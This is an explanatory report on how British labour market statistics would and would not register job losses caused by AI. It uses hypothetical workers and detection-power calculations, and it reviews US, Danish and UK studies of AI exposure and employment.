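The change in a firm's workforce is the number of people it hires minus the number who leave. A firm of 1,000 that normally loses and replaces 150 people a year could shrink to 850 without dismissing anyone, by not replacing those who leave. The total number of payrolled employees would show only that 150 jobs had gone. Data on hires and departures would show that departures were normal and hiring had stopped, which is how displacement would look if firms used AI instead of recruiting.

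Because LEED identifies the firm, it could also show whether hiring fell at businesses whose productivity was rising or at businesses in trouble. A fall in hiring alongside higher output per worker would be more consistent with automation than with weak sales. It would still not prove AI was responsible, because new machinery or better management can have the same effect. Researchers would also need to know which firms use AI and which occupations they have stopped recruiting for, and payroll returns record neither.

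## How job loss from AI would appear in each source

Displacement by AI affects the Labour Force Survey, the Claimant Count and the payroll count differently, depending on whether people lose jobs, hours or clients, or are never hired. The examples here are six imaginary people who all lose work to AI in the spring or summer of 2026 and whom the ONS interviews in late May and again in late August.

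### Six people who lose work

The team leader in Leeds lost her job on 20 April and is looking for another. Her £30,000 in savings does not affect her JSA, so she is in the Claimant Count from May until her payments run out in October. She drops out of the payroll count in late April. The survey counts her as unemployed at both interviews, and in May she also adds to its redundancy estimate because she lost her job within the previous three months. Average pay in the payroll records may even rise in the month she leaves, because the records include redundancy payments, according to an ONS guide to labour market sources.

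An administrator at a letting agency earns the National Living Wage and already receives a little UC towards her rent. Her employer starts using AI to draft its letters and cuts her hours from 30 a week to 14. The LFS still counts her as employed, and payroll records still include her, at lower pay. But she now earns less than 18 hours' pay at the National Living Wage, so DWP moves her into the Searching for Work group and she joins the Claimant Count even though she still has a job.

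The LFS does record her shorter hours, but less reliably than her employment status. The 2021 edition of the *Labour Force Survey User Guide* describes how, in spring 2020, the ONS carried forward old answers for people who missed an interview. Early checks found that this changed the headline rates by less than 0.1 percentage points but understated the fall in hours by 2 to 3 per cent.

A student graduates in June. An accountancy firm that usually hires a trainee each summer has not opened the post, because AI now does much of a trainee's work. He looks for other jobs, lives with his parents and does not claim benefits. In August the LFS counts him as unemployed, but he has not been dismissed, so he is not in the redundancy estimate. The payroll total is one lower than it would have been, but it has not fallen. The missing post is not in the vacancy figures either, because the ONS counts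 only posts that employers are actively trying to fill from outside.

Suppose a freelance translator loses half her clients. She still does some paid work every week, so the LFS counts her as employed, with shorter hours. Her husband's salary rules out UC, so she doesn't appear in the benefit figures, and the payroll figures don't record her loss because she has never been on a payroll. If she then takes a Saturday job in a shop to make up some of the money, the number of payrolled employees rises by one. The LFS is the ONS's only source on self-employment. The ONS's separate count of jobs mostly uses business surveys, but it takes its self-employment figures from the LFS, so it offers no independent check.

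A 62-year-old insurance clerk takes voluntary redundancy in April, applies for jobs for a few weeks and gives up in June. He lives on his savings and does not claim benefits. The Labour Force Survey records him as unemployed at his May interview and economically inactive at his August interview. In the payroll records, his departure looks the same as an ordinary retirement.

A copywriter loses her job on 20 April and starts in a supermarket on 11 May, on two thirds of her old pay. Even if she claimed UC in between, the claimant count on 14 May excludes her because she had already closed the claim. The payroll count leaves her out for three weeks and then includes her again. The LFS counts her as employed in May, and her lost job appears in the headline tables only in the redundancy estimate.

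| | LFS | Claimant Count | Payrolled employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team leader with savings | Unemployed; redundancy in May | Included from May to October | Leaves in April |
| Administrator on shorter hours | Employed, fewer hours | Joins, though still working | Still included, at lower pay |
| Graduate not hired | Unemployed from the summer | Not included | Never included |
| Freelance translator | Employed, fewer hours | Not included | Joins in July, through the shop job |
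| Insurance clerk | Unemployed in May, inactive in August; redundancy in May | Not included | Leaves in April |
| Copywriter in a worse job | Employed; redundancy in May | Not included | Leaves for three weeks |
| **Change in the total by August** | **2 more unemployed** | **2 more claimants** | **1 fewer employee** |

By August, AI has displaced six people, but unemployment and the Claimant Count have each risen by two and payrolls have fallen by one. The team leader is the only person in both the unemployment total and the Claimant Count, and she leaves the Claimant Count in the autumn. The redundancy estimate includes three of the six, two of whom are no longer unemployed by August.

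### From displaced people to published totals

The same reasoning works for large numbers. If AI displaces D people, then:

rise in LFS unemployment = D × share who are jobless, searching and available

rise in the Claimant Count = D × share who are eligible and claiming

Nobody knows these shares for people displaced by AI, and they depend on who those people are. The table uses invented shares for 100,000 people in each of four groups.

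| 100,000 displaced people | Jobless and searching | Eligible and claiming | Rise in LFS unemployment | Rise in Claimant Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-career staff, many with savings or a working partner | 60% | 25% | 60,000 | 25,000 |
| Low-paid staff, mostly on shorter hours | 15% | 45% | 15,000 | 45,000 |
| Graduates whom employers did not hire | 55% | 15% | 55,000 | 15,000 |
| Older staff, most of whom stop work | 10% | 5% | 10,000 | 5,000 |

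The same amount of displacement can therefore raise unemployment by 10,000 to 60,000. Conversely, a rise of 30,000 in unemployment could mean 50,000 displaced mid-career staff or 300,000 displaced older staff. The Claimant Count helps a little, because claims rising faster than unemployment would point to low-paid workers losing hours, but two totals are not enough to work out both the number of people displaced and the two shares.

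ONS's *Labour Force Survey Redundancy Tables* include re-employment rates for people made redundant, which could replace a guess about how many have found work. The rates do not cover the administrator, the graduate or the translator, because they were not made redundant.

Both formulas also leave out knock-on effects. The copywriter's supermarket job might otherwise have gone to someone who is now unemployed, even though AI does none of the work in that occupation.

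The shares also change over time, and the two figures come out on different schedules. Suppose 100,000 people lose their jobs on 30 April 2026. Of these, 60 per cent are jobless and searching in May, and the share falls by five percentage points a month as people find work or give up. Only 20 per cent are claiming by the count date in May. The share is 35 per cent in June and July, then 32, 28 and 25 per cent in the next three months. On the ONS's actual release dates, the figures would have shown:

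| Release date | LFS period | Rise in LFS unemployment | Count date | Rise in Claimant Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June | February to April | 0 | 14 May | 20,000 |
| 21 July | March to May | 20,000 | 11 June | 35,000 |
| 18 August | April to June | 38,000 | 9 July | 35,000 |
| 15 September | May to July | 55,000 | 13 August | 32,000 |
| 20 October | June to August | 50,000 | 10 September | 28,000 |
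| 17 November | July to September | 45,000 | 8 October | 25,000 |

The July release shows unemployment rising by only 20,000 because the survey estimate averages three months, and two of them came before the job losses. The rise in claims is larger than the rise in unemployment in June and July, and smaller from August. In September, unemployment is still rising while claims are falling, although both figures describe the same 100,000 people and no further jobs have been lost since April.

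### The smallest change the survey can detect

Researchers usually plan a study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change, which they call its power. They also usually accept a 5 per cent risk of reporting a change when there is none, so they report a change only if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.

If the true change were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all samples would give a smaller estimate and miss it. The true change has to be larger, so that 80 per cent of samples give an estimate beyond the line. In a normal distribution, 80 per cent of values lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the middle. So:

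smallest detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

The ONS's margin of error of 101,000 on a quarterly change in unemployment implies a standard error of about 51,500. The smallest detectable change is about 144,000 people over a quarter and about 189,000 over a year.

If AI displaced 50,000 people nationally in one quarter, a far smaller shock, the survey would have only a 16 per cent chance of detecting the rise in unemployment, even if all of them looked for work. If 55 per cent were looking, as in the September figures above, the chance would be 8 per cent, little higher than the 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. With 55 per cent looking, AI would have to displace about 260,000 people in a quarter for the survey to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise.

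The redundancy estimate is much more sensitive. Its margin on a quarterly change is 31,000, so the smallest detectable change is about 44,000. If 50,000 more people than usual were made redundant in a quarter, the survey would have almost a 90 per cent chance of detecting the increase. The estimate includes people who have already found other work, but it misses jobs that firms cut by not hiring. It also lags, because interviewers ask about the previous three months. The ONS says that a redundancy in the estimates happened three to five months ago.

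Researchers can also look only at occupations with high AI exposure scores. Suppose the survey includes 3,000 economically active people whose current or last job was in one of these occupations, and 4 per cent of them, or 120 people, are unemployed. For a simple random sample:

standard error = √(0.04 × 0.96 / 3,000) = 0.0036, or 0.36 percentage points

The smallest detectable rise from a fixed unemployment rate of 4 per cent is about 1.0 percentage point, to 5 per cent. The survey's design effect of about 1.5 raises this to 1.2 points. A comparison with a year earlier has sampling error in both figures. If the error grows by the same proportion as it does for national unemployment, the smallest detectable change is about 1.7 points.

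Those 3,000 people represent about 2.7 million workers, so 1.7 points is about 46,000 people, a quarter of the 189,000 needed nationally. Looking at a smaller group helps because it excludes chance variation among the other 33 million or so workers. If the shock of 50,000 fell entirely on these occupations, the survey would have a good chance of detecting it within a year, provided everyone affected was still looking for work. If only 55 per cent were, the chance would be about 40 per cent.

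This advantage depends on choosing the right occupations in advance, and it soon disappears as the group gets smaller. With 300 sampled people instead of 3,000, unemployment would have to rise from 4 to more than 7 per cent to be detectable, even before allowing for the design effect. People displaced by AI may also be in the wrong group. The copywriter would count as a supermarket worker, and the graduate, if his only previous job was in a bar, as a former bar worker.

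Researchers could also follow individuals from one quarter to the next. The ONS dataset that does this held 27,623 people in January to March 2026, more than twice as many as at its low point in late 2023. If exposed occupations made up the same share of this dataset as of the main one, it would include about 1,000 people in those occupations. If 1 per cent of them normally moved from work to unemployment each quarter, that would be ten people, and the rate would have to almost double before researchers could detect a change.

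### What claims and payrolls can detect

The Claimant Count and the payroll count have no sampling error, so revisions and ordinary monthly movements limit what they can detect.

If 35 per cent of 50,000 displaced people claimed, the Claimant Count would rise by 17,500. That is less than the usual error of about 20,000 in the first estimate, so the rise would be uncertain until the following month. It would then stand out, because the revised monthly rises for March, April and September 2026 were all below 10,000. A rule change can still mask such a rise or produce a similar one, as the higher earnings threshold did in 2024.

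Payroll records would show all 50,000 if everyone had left payrolls and none had found another job. But the first estimate is again unreliable. In September 2026 the ONS estimated that the number of payrolled employees had fallen by 145,000 over the year to August, and a month later it revised the fall to 111,000, a difference of 34,000. A sudden fall of 50,000 would be clear once nearly all the returns were in. Spread over a year, the same loss would be about 4,000 people a month, which is less than the rate at which payrolls were already falling.

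The ONS's new linked data on hiring and departures can also show employers hiring less. *New insights on labour market dynamics from UK Linked Employer-Employee Data (LEED)* (2026) reports that hires in February 2026 equalled 3.3 per cent of all payroll jobs, and departures 3.5 per cent. Each is about a million jobs. An extra 50,000 dismissals in one month would raise the departure rate by less than 0.2 percentage points.

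The hiring and departure rates have both fallen since 2022, and are now 0.8 and 0.6 points below their levels before the pandemic. Hiring has fallen most for people under 25, and business and professional services had the largest falls in both rates. This is what the graduate's case would look like on a large scale. But when fewer people leave their jobs, employers need fewer replacements, which could account for up to three quarters of the fall in hiring. Low hiring may also reduce departures, because people are less likely to leave when there are few jobs to move to.

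The linked data could also help identify people who take worse jobs, though not yet by much. In 2025, 56 per cent of job-to-job moves were to firms with higher average weekly earnings. The other 44 per cent were not, so a move like the copywriter's is too common to be evidence of displacement by itself. These figures also compare average pay at each firm, and a worker's own pay may have changed differently.

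### Which sources record occupation

The LFS is the only one of the three monthly sources that records occupation. The *User Guide* lists questions on people's current occupation, the occupation and industry of their last job, when they left it and what they were doing 12 months earlier. Researchers can therefore identify unemployed people who used to work in call centres and people who have moved from copywriting to shop work. The survey also covers benefits, so it could give a rough idea of how many unemployed people claim them.

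Most of this detail is only in the individual records that researchers use. The published tables break down unemployment and redundancies by the industry of people's last job, not by occupation.

| Source | Occupation | Why a job ended | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFS | Current and last job | Redundancy in the past three months | About seven weeks after the three-month period |
| Claimant Count | No | No | Five to six weeks after the count date |
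| Payrolled employees | No | No | Two to three weeks after the month ends |
| Linked hiring and departures data | No | No | Nine months for the first release |
| Annual Survey of Hours and Earnings | Current job | No | About six months |

For the Annual Survey of Hours and Earnings, the ONS draws a 1 per cent sample of employees from payroll records and asks their employers about their pay, hours and occupation. This avoids relying on relatives to guess someone's job title, but the survey takes place only every April and leaves out anyone without an employee job. It could show that there were fewer call-centre workers than a year earlier, but not what had happened to those who left.

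Job adverts are a faster source, as the ONS has published counts of online adverts from the search site Adzuna with a delay of only six days. Adzuna sorts adverts by job title or description, while the ONS's Vacancy Survey sorts vacancies by the employer's industry, so a retailer's vacancies for lorry drivers and cleaners count as retail. A fall in adverts for trainee accountants would be an early sign of the graduate's problem, though one advert can cover several posts, and employers fill some jobs without advertising.

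Combining sources to fill these gaps means mixing figures from different periods. On 17 November 2026, ActionForex's *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6%* (2026) reported the lower rate alongside payroll losses of 34,000 and the fewest vacancies since 2014 outside the pandemic. The unemployment rate covered July to September, while the payroll figure covered October. If a large firm had dismissed its call-centre staff in early October, only the payroll figure could have included them.

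### Why none of them records AI as the cause

The LFS comes closest to recording a cause, because it asks people why they left a job. The possible answers include redundancy and voluntary redundancy, but not why the employer cut the post. Adding "replaced by AI" would help only when the worker knew. A team leader might know that a chatbot now answers her customers, but a translator might know only that clients have stopped writing to her. A graduate would not know that an accountancy firm had ever considered hiring someone.

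Other causes can produce the same records. The ONS reported in October 2026 that smaller firms were still saying they might not be recruiting because of higher labour costs. Helen Gray, in Vigar's briefing, pointed to the loss of 140,000 jobs in a year in hospitality and retail, where many young people find their first job. The LFS records an unemployed graduate the same way whether they would have worked in a shop or as a trainee accountant.

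Even someone who knew everything about a firm could not always say how many of its job losses AI caused. Suppose an insurer with 200 call handlers loses customers, so calls fall by 20 per cent, and it then uses AI to answer 30 per cent of the remaining calls. It now needs 112 handlers (200 × 0.8 × 0.7) and dismisses 88. Without AI it would have kept 160, so AI accounts for 48 of the losses. But if the customers had stayed, AI alone would have removed 60 jobs. Both figures are correct, but the first measures AI's effect after the fall in calls and the second measures it without that fall. Neither shows which of the 88 people lost their jobs to AI.

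## What studies of AI and employment find with surveys, claims and payrolls

No official source records AI as the reason a job ended or never opened, so researchers have to infer its effect. Most compare how workers in occupations exposed to AI have fared since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with how others have. Some have found no effect on jobs. Others have found that young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen well behind that of other workers, and economists disagree about how much of that gap AI explains.

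### Comparing exposed and less exposed workers

Suppose a town had 1,000 office clerks and 1,000 builders in 2022, and has 950 clerks and 1,030 builders in 2026. AI can do much of a clerk's work and little of a builder's. The number of clerks fell by 5 per cent and the number of builders rose by 3 per cent, a gap of 8 percentage points. Economists call this gap, the change in one group minus the change in another, a difference-in-differences. The method uses the change in builders to estimate how the number of clerks would have changed without AI.

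With hundreds of occupations and many months of data, researchers estimate the same thing with a regression:

Yₒₜ = αₒ + γₜ + β(Eₒ × Postₜ) + εₒₜ

Yₒₜ is the outcome for occupation o in month t, such as the logarithm of its employment. αₒ is the occupation's usual level, and γₜ is whatever affected all occupations that month, such as a recession. Eₒ is the occupation's exposure score, and Postₜ is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterwards. εₒₜ is the variation the other terms don't explain. If exposure runs from 0 to 1, a β of −0.08 means that employment in a fully exposed occupation fell about 8 per cent relative to an unexposed one.

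The method assumes that, without AI, both groups would have changed at the same rate. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the groups moved together before 2022. Many also run an event study, which estimates β separately for each month and shows when the groups began to diverge.

Even with a perfect comparison group, β measures only a relative change. If 20 young people who would have become clerks become builders instead, the town has 980 clerks and 1,020 builders, and the estimate is −4 points, although nobody is out of work. If AI removed 5 per cent of jobs in both occupations, the estimate would be zero.

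### What can spoil the comparison

β will also include the effect of any other change that influenced exposed and less exposed occupations differently after 2022. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) lists several such changes in the United States. The central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology firms were cutting back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. From the 2022 tax year, firms had to spread the cost of developing software, including developers' salaries, over five years instead of deducting it at once.

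The pandemic distorts the earlier years too, because people in exposed occupations could often work from home. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) compares US occupations from 2015 to 2024, but the comparison fails the standard test of whether the groups were moving together before ChatGPT. The yearly employment estimates for exposed occupations averaged −0.35 before 2020 but were 0.94 in 2020 and 0.56 in 2021, so a later fall could be a return to normal.

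In Britain, other changes also make AI's effect on employment harder to isolate. Schlicht (2026), in *Canaries in the column?*, an article on the Bank of England's staff blog, lists increases in the National Living Wage, changes to employers' National Insurance contributions, over-hiring and remote work. A higher minimum wage mostly affects low-paid jobs such as cleaning and waiting tables, which have low AI exposure scores. It could reduce employment in those jobs, which would make exposed occupations look stronger by comparison and hide some of AI's effect. The American technology slump would instead exaggerate that effect.

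The exposure score is another source of error. Many studies use ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. Each task in a US government database scores 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks. Software developers score 0.87 and roofers 0.04. Other researchers use language models to rate the tasks, as in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), or count how often people use AI for each task.

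Scores of this kind are a better guide to what AI could do than to what it is used for. Across 333 occupations, the correlation between the econometrics paper's corrected score and the share of workers who said they used AI was only 0.28. The Economic Innovation Group (2025), a US research organisation, repeated its tests with five scores and got similar results each time. The findings are therefore less likely to come from a quirk of one score, but all five could share a weakness, since most rate the same list of tasks.

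### What household surveys show

The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, tracks the US labour market with the Current Population Survey (CPS), the American equivalent of the LFS. Its main measure is the occupational mix, meaning each occupation's share of all jobs. A common way to summarise a change in the mix is to add the changes in every share, ignoring plus and minus signs, and halve the total. If three occupations go from 40, 30 and 30 per cent of jobs to 38, 31 and 31, the mix has changed by 2 per cent.

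If AI were automating jobs at scale, the most exposed occupations should be shrinking as a share of employment. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes a largely stable labour market over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In June 2026, after the researchers had updated their work, Kelly (2026) reported in *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* that the change in the mix of occupations still resembled that of the early years of the internet. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that the mix changed somewhat faster in the first months than after earlier technologies.

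This is good evidence against mass displacement. It is much weaker evidence about smaller groups, because an occupation can keep its share of jobs while employers stop hiring beginners and keep experienced staff.

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, a report from the AI company Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) used a score called observed exposure, which combines what language models could do with what people use Anthropic's model Claude for. According to British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story*, they found that unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers was indistinguishable from that among workers with no exposure.

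They did find that young workers started new jobs in exposed occupations less often. TechInformed reports that the monthly rate fell by about half a percentage point, while the rate for less exposed occupations stayed around 2 per cent. Since ChatGPT's release, the rate in exposed occupations has been 14 per cent lower on average than in 2022, a result that is barely statistically significant. Slower hiring need not raise the unemployment rate, because the young people who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found other work or gone back to college.

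Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, combined the CPS with a US government survey of vacancies and staff turnover. They similarly found that, since language models arrived, the rates at which people find jobs and switch employers have fallen more for workers with high AI exposure than for others. Household surveys can therefore detect slower hiring even when they show no rise in unemployment.

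Serôdio's *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?* uses British data up to March 2026 from the ONS's Annual Population Survey, which draws on LFS interviews. After ChatGPT's release, employment grew between 1.7 and 6.1 per cent faster in an occupation at the 90th percentile of AI exposure than in one at the 10th percentile. The number of full-time programmers and software developers rose by 18,000 in the year to March 2026, although their employment was still below its 2023 peak.

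Serôdio doesn't conclude that AI created these jobs, because exposed occupations were already growing faster before ChatGPT. He attributes the weakness of less exposed occupations partly to Britain's high cost of building, which has reduced work for bricklayers and scaffolders. The survey's recovery is also a reason for caution, because if many of the payrolled workers it had been missing worked in offices, their return to the sample accounts for some of the growth in exposed occupations.

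A change in survey methods can greatly change estimates of AI's effect on employment. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) tested whether exposed occupations in European countries grew more slowly where and when an index of AI hiring was higher. All the estimates were negative, ranging from −0.34 to −1.69 depending on how exposure was scored, but at most two were statistically significant at the usual level. Of the 1,458 observations, 14 showed employment growing by more than about 22 per cent in a year, mostly because of a survey redesign in 2021. Removing those 14 halved the main estimate.

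The Australian government has also found no acceleration in the shift of jobs between occupations, though DEWR's *AI and employment in Australia* (2026) reports weaker conditions in some occupations highly exposed to AI.

### What unemployment insurance claims show

US states record the previous occupation of people who claim unemployment insurance, a benefit for workers who have lost their jobs. Frank, Ahn and Moro used these records for 2010 to 2020 in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (2025). Frank, Javadian Sabet and others have extended the series to October 2025 to see whether claims rose after ChatGPT appeared.

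For each state, month and broad occupational group, they calculate:

unemployment risk = 4C / (4C + E)

C is the number of people claiming in one week of the month, and E is the number employed in that group. With 1,000 claimants and 96,000 employees, the risk is 4,000 / 100,000, or 4 per cent. Multiplying C by four is meant to convert a weekly count into a monthly one, but it counts someone who claims all month four times, so the estimated risk is probably too high. This has little effect on comparisons between groups and months, because the researchers treat them all the same way.

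Workers exposed to AI normally have a lower risk of claiming unemployment benefits than builders or cleaners. The gap widened in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home, narrowed sharply from early 2022, and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. After ChatGPT's release, the average risk was 87 per cent higher than in the earlier months of 2022 for computer and mathematical occupations, the most exposed group, and 5 per cent higher for construction.

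Those percentages are weaker evidence of displacement than they look, because they are measured against early 2022, an unusually good time to have an office job. Claims in the most exposed occupations started rising months before ChatGPT appeared and levelled off afterwards. If AI had caused the rise, claims should have kept growing as more firms adopted it.

Frank and colleagues also tested interest rates. A model that dates the change to ChatGPT gives a large and highly significant effect. When they let exposed occupations respond differently to the US policy rate, the ChatGPT effect is no longer significant and explains almost none of the variation. The result therefore depends heavily on what else is in the model, but this does not prove that interest rates were the cause. The policy rate is the same nationwide and rose at about the same time as several other changes, so the interest-rate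 term could be capturing the effect of any of them.

The claims data also have gaps. California, home to many technology firms, reported no claimants in 20 of the 22 occupational groups for more than half the months between January 2020 and October 2025 because it was not matching claimants' occupations to the national classification. Frank and colleagues found the same overall pattern without California, but that does not show what happened in the state.

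California Policy Lab's *Tracking AI Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026) uses the state's own records to fill this gap, and finds suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. Frank and colleagues also found that the risk for computer workers rose after ChatGPT in a few states, including California and Washington, and they accept that the timing of the rise cannot rule out AI as a cause in those states.

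Unemployment claims also exclude graduates who have never had a job, since they have no insurance to claim on. Frank and colleagues therefore examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier cohorts, and for the classes of 2021 and 2022 the shortfall began before ChatGPT's release. Recent graduates entering exposed jobs also seemed to take longer than their peers to find work, but for the class of 2023 that result disappeared when the researchers followed every cohort for the same 12 months.

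### Payroll records of young workers

The best-known evidence of an effect comes from ADP, which runs payrolls covering more than 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows the same group of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. Unlike HMRC's payroll records, ADP's include job titles, which the researchers matched to occupations and exposure scores. About 30 per cent of the titles were missing, and the researchers filled the gaps where they could from the same worker's records in other months.

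They divided occupations into five groups by exposure and compared employment with its level in November 2022:

| Employees in the ADP sample | Change to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | +4% |
| Aged 22 to 25, all occupations | −2% |
| Aged 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Aged 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |

Young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen by 11 per cent. If it had grown by 10 per cent instead, it would be higher than it is now, and the shortfall against that level is 19 per cent (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gave a shortfall of 15 per cent in July 2025. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10 per cent, so experienced workers had no comparable shortfall.

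Firms hired fewer exposed young workers, and those already employed left their employers less often than before, so the shortfall does not mean that 19 per cent of these young people lost their jobs. Some of those who missed out probably took less exposed jobs, which shrinks the exposed group and enlarges the less exposed one, as with the clerks who became builders. Employment of everyone aged 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9 per cent. They make up less than a tenth of the sample, so the fall is less than 0.2 per cent of all its jobs. A large change for one group of beginners is therefore consistent with the stable totals that the Yale researchers found.

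The strongest reason to suspect AI is that employment growth differs with how people use it. Anthropic classifies requests to Claude by whether people hand over a task or get help with it, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues put both measures into one regression. Employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was lower in occupations where people handed over tasks more often, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation, a typical difference between occupations. Getting help had no significant effect for this age group and a small positive one for workers over 40. Interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern. But occupations differ in other ways too, and people may hand over tasks that firms were already cutting back.

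### Critics and replies

The first objection is that the figures reflect a worse job market for graduates, regardless of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. When they adjusted for the share of workers in each occupation with a degree, the difference halved to 9 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

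They reply that a job's need for college education may be what exposes it to AI, since language models are best at the written knowledge that colleges teach. In that case, controlling for education removes part of AI's real effect. The data cannot settle this, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 per cent graduates. The decline also appears in occupations that employ few graduates, so a weak graduate job market cannot be the whole explanation.

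Another objection concerns timing. In the ADP data, employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic and then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the boom, and the other 17 took relative employment below its level in 2018 and 2019. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have ended in late 2022, when the pandemic gain had been reversed. Instead, relative employment kept falling for more than three years, while interest rates stopped rising and then came down.

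This is a good answer to the claim that the pandemic explains everything, but not to Frank and colleagues' point that a decline already under way in early 2022 cannot have started with ChatGPT. The two groups agree more than their titles suggest, because one studies how the decline began and the other how long it has lasted. Interest rates could have started a decline that AI has prolonged.

The two studies disagree more directly about interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used estimates of how strongly each occupation had responded to rate changes before 2020, and found that controlling for this response made almost no difference to their results. Frank and colleagues estimated the response from data since 2015. The older estimates may be a poor guide to 2022, because they mostly reflect manufacturing and construction. The newer ones are more relevant, but they may attribute to interest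 rates the effects of other things that happened at the same time.

Lambert and Schindler (2026) suggest remote work as the cause, because training a beginner is harder when colleagues are at home. Using online profiles and job adverts, they found that allowing for remote work greatly weakened the link with AI exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the test on ADP data as closely as they could and still found a link with AI. They think the results differ because of the data, although the two studies also measured junior staff differently, one by job title and the other by age.

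Finally, the paper's main estimate has changed. Earlier versions emphasised a comparison between occupations within the same firm, which removes problems that affect whole firms, and gave a decline of 13 per cent and later 16 per cent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now emphasise the simple 19 per cent shortfall, and say that the within-firm estimates were more sensitive to improvements in how they processed the data. Those estimates still show a decline, but their precision varies with the sample of firms. The 19 per cent figure is easier to understand but does less to exclude other explanations, and the researchers present it as a description, not as the effect of AI.

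Payroll data for whole industries show no such decline. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) found that employment across 72 US industries up to the first quarter of 2026 was no weaker where exposure to AI was higher. According to the paper, slow adoption and no effect look the same in industry totals. A Stanford Digital Economy Lab note (2026) describes a similar split. Johnston and Makridis found that employment grew in more exposed sectors, while Tucker, at the US Census Bureau, found that exposed industries hired fewer young people.

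### Danish surveys linked to payroll records

All these studies infer AI's influence from people's occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, instead asked workers in Denmark whether they used it. They invited 115,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and customer support staff, to take a survey in late 2024. About 25,000 responded, from 7,000 workplaces. Denmark's statistics office linked their answers to monthly government records of earnings, hours and occupation.

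The equation resembles the earlier one but replaces the exposure score with Aᵢ, which is 1 if person i uses AI chatbots and 0 otherwise. It compares people in the same occupation, so a slump affecting all accountants cancels out. In the records, chatbot users whose employers encouraged them earned about 9 per cent more than similar non-users without such encouragement, but they already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Comparing each person with their own past earnings removed the difference.

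Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 per cent two years after ChatGPT's release, even though 85 per cent of users said they had spent the time they saved on other tasks. Users were more likely to have changed occupation, which shows that the method can detect changes.

They then compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that didn't. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark, as in the ADP data, but by no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. This is the strongest evidence against AI as the cause, because it compares workplaces by AI adoption rather than occupations by AI exposure.

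Humlum and Vestergaard's study has two limits. First, if all accountancy firms hire fewer trainees because they expect AI to do the work, comparing firms that have adopted it with the rest will show no difference. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for signs of wider effects and found that the 11 occupations had kept a stable fifth of all hours worked. Second, the data stop in December 2024. Frank and colleagues note that the length of task AI can complete has since doubled about every three months, so a result from 2024 is weak evidence about agents that work alone for hours.

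Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Storm, Different Boats* that the age mix of Swedish employers' staff shifted after generative AI arrived, with no matching fall in total demand for labour.

### Job adverts and online profiles in Britain

Schlicht analysed ONS data on online job adverts up to early 2026. She combined several AI exposure scores, recalculated them for British occupations and checked them against firms' reports of using AI. Adverts fell by 15 per cent in the most exposed third of occupational groups, 10 per cent in the middle third and 6 per cent in the least exposed. Customer service adverts fell by 23 per cent and administrative ones by 22 per cent.

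Across 26 occupational groups, AI exposure and growth in job adverts had a strong negative correlation (−0.70). Across industries the correlation was only 0.08, so HMRC's industry figures alone would not have shown the pattern.

These results may be compatible with Serôdio's finding that exposed occupations have grown, because adverts measure firms' efforts to recruit, while employment counts everyone in work. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers. In the first year 150 leave and firms recruit 160, so employment grows to 1,010. In the second year only 100 leave and firms recruit 120, so adverts fall by a quarter while employment grows to 1,030. British adverts could be falling because fewer people are changing jobs, although that would not by itself explain why the fall is larger in exposed occupations.

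*Entry-level hiring in the UK*, which LinkedIn and the AI & the Future of Work Unit published with the government, reports that hiring in April 2026 was 14 per cent lower than a year before. Of 38 entry-level occupations, 30 were declining, with falls of 29 per cent for accountants and 27 per cent for software engineers. Yet Serôdio's survey figures show that the number of full-time developers rose over almost the same year. Firms may be keeping or recruiting experienced developers while taking on fewer beginners, though LinkedIn's data cover only its members.

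Entry-level hiring fell about as fast as all hiring, which points to a generally weak market more than to AI. The differences between occupations fit an AI effect better, because information-processing jobs fell most while sales and customer-facing jobs grew. This differs partly from Schlicht's figures, in which customer service had one of the largest falls, but the two sources group jobs differently and cover different periods.

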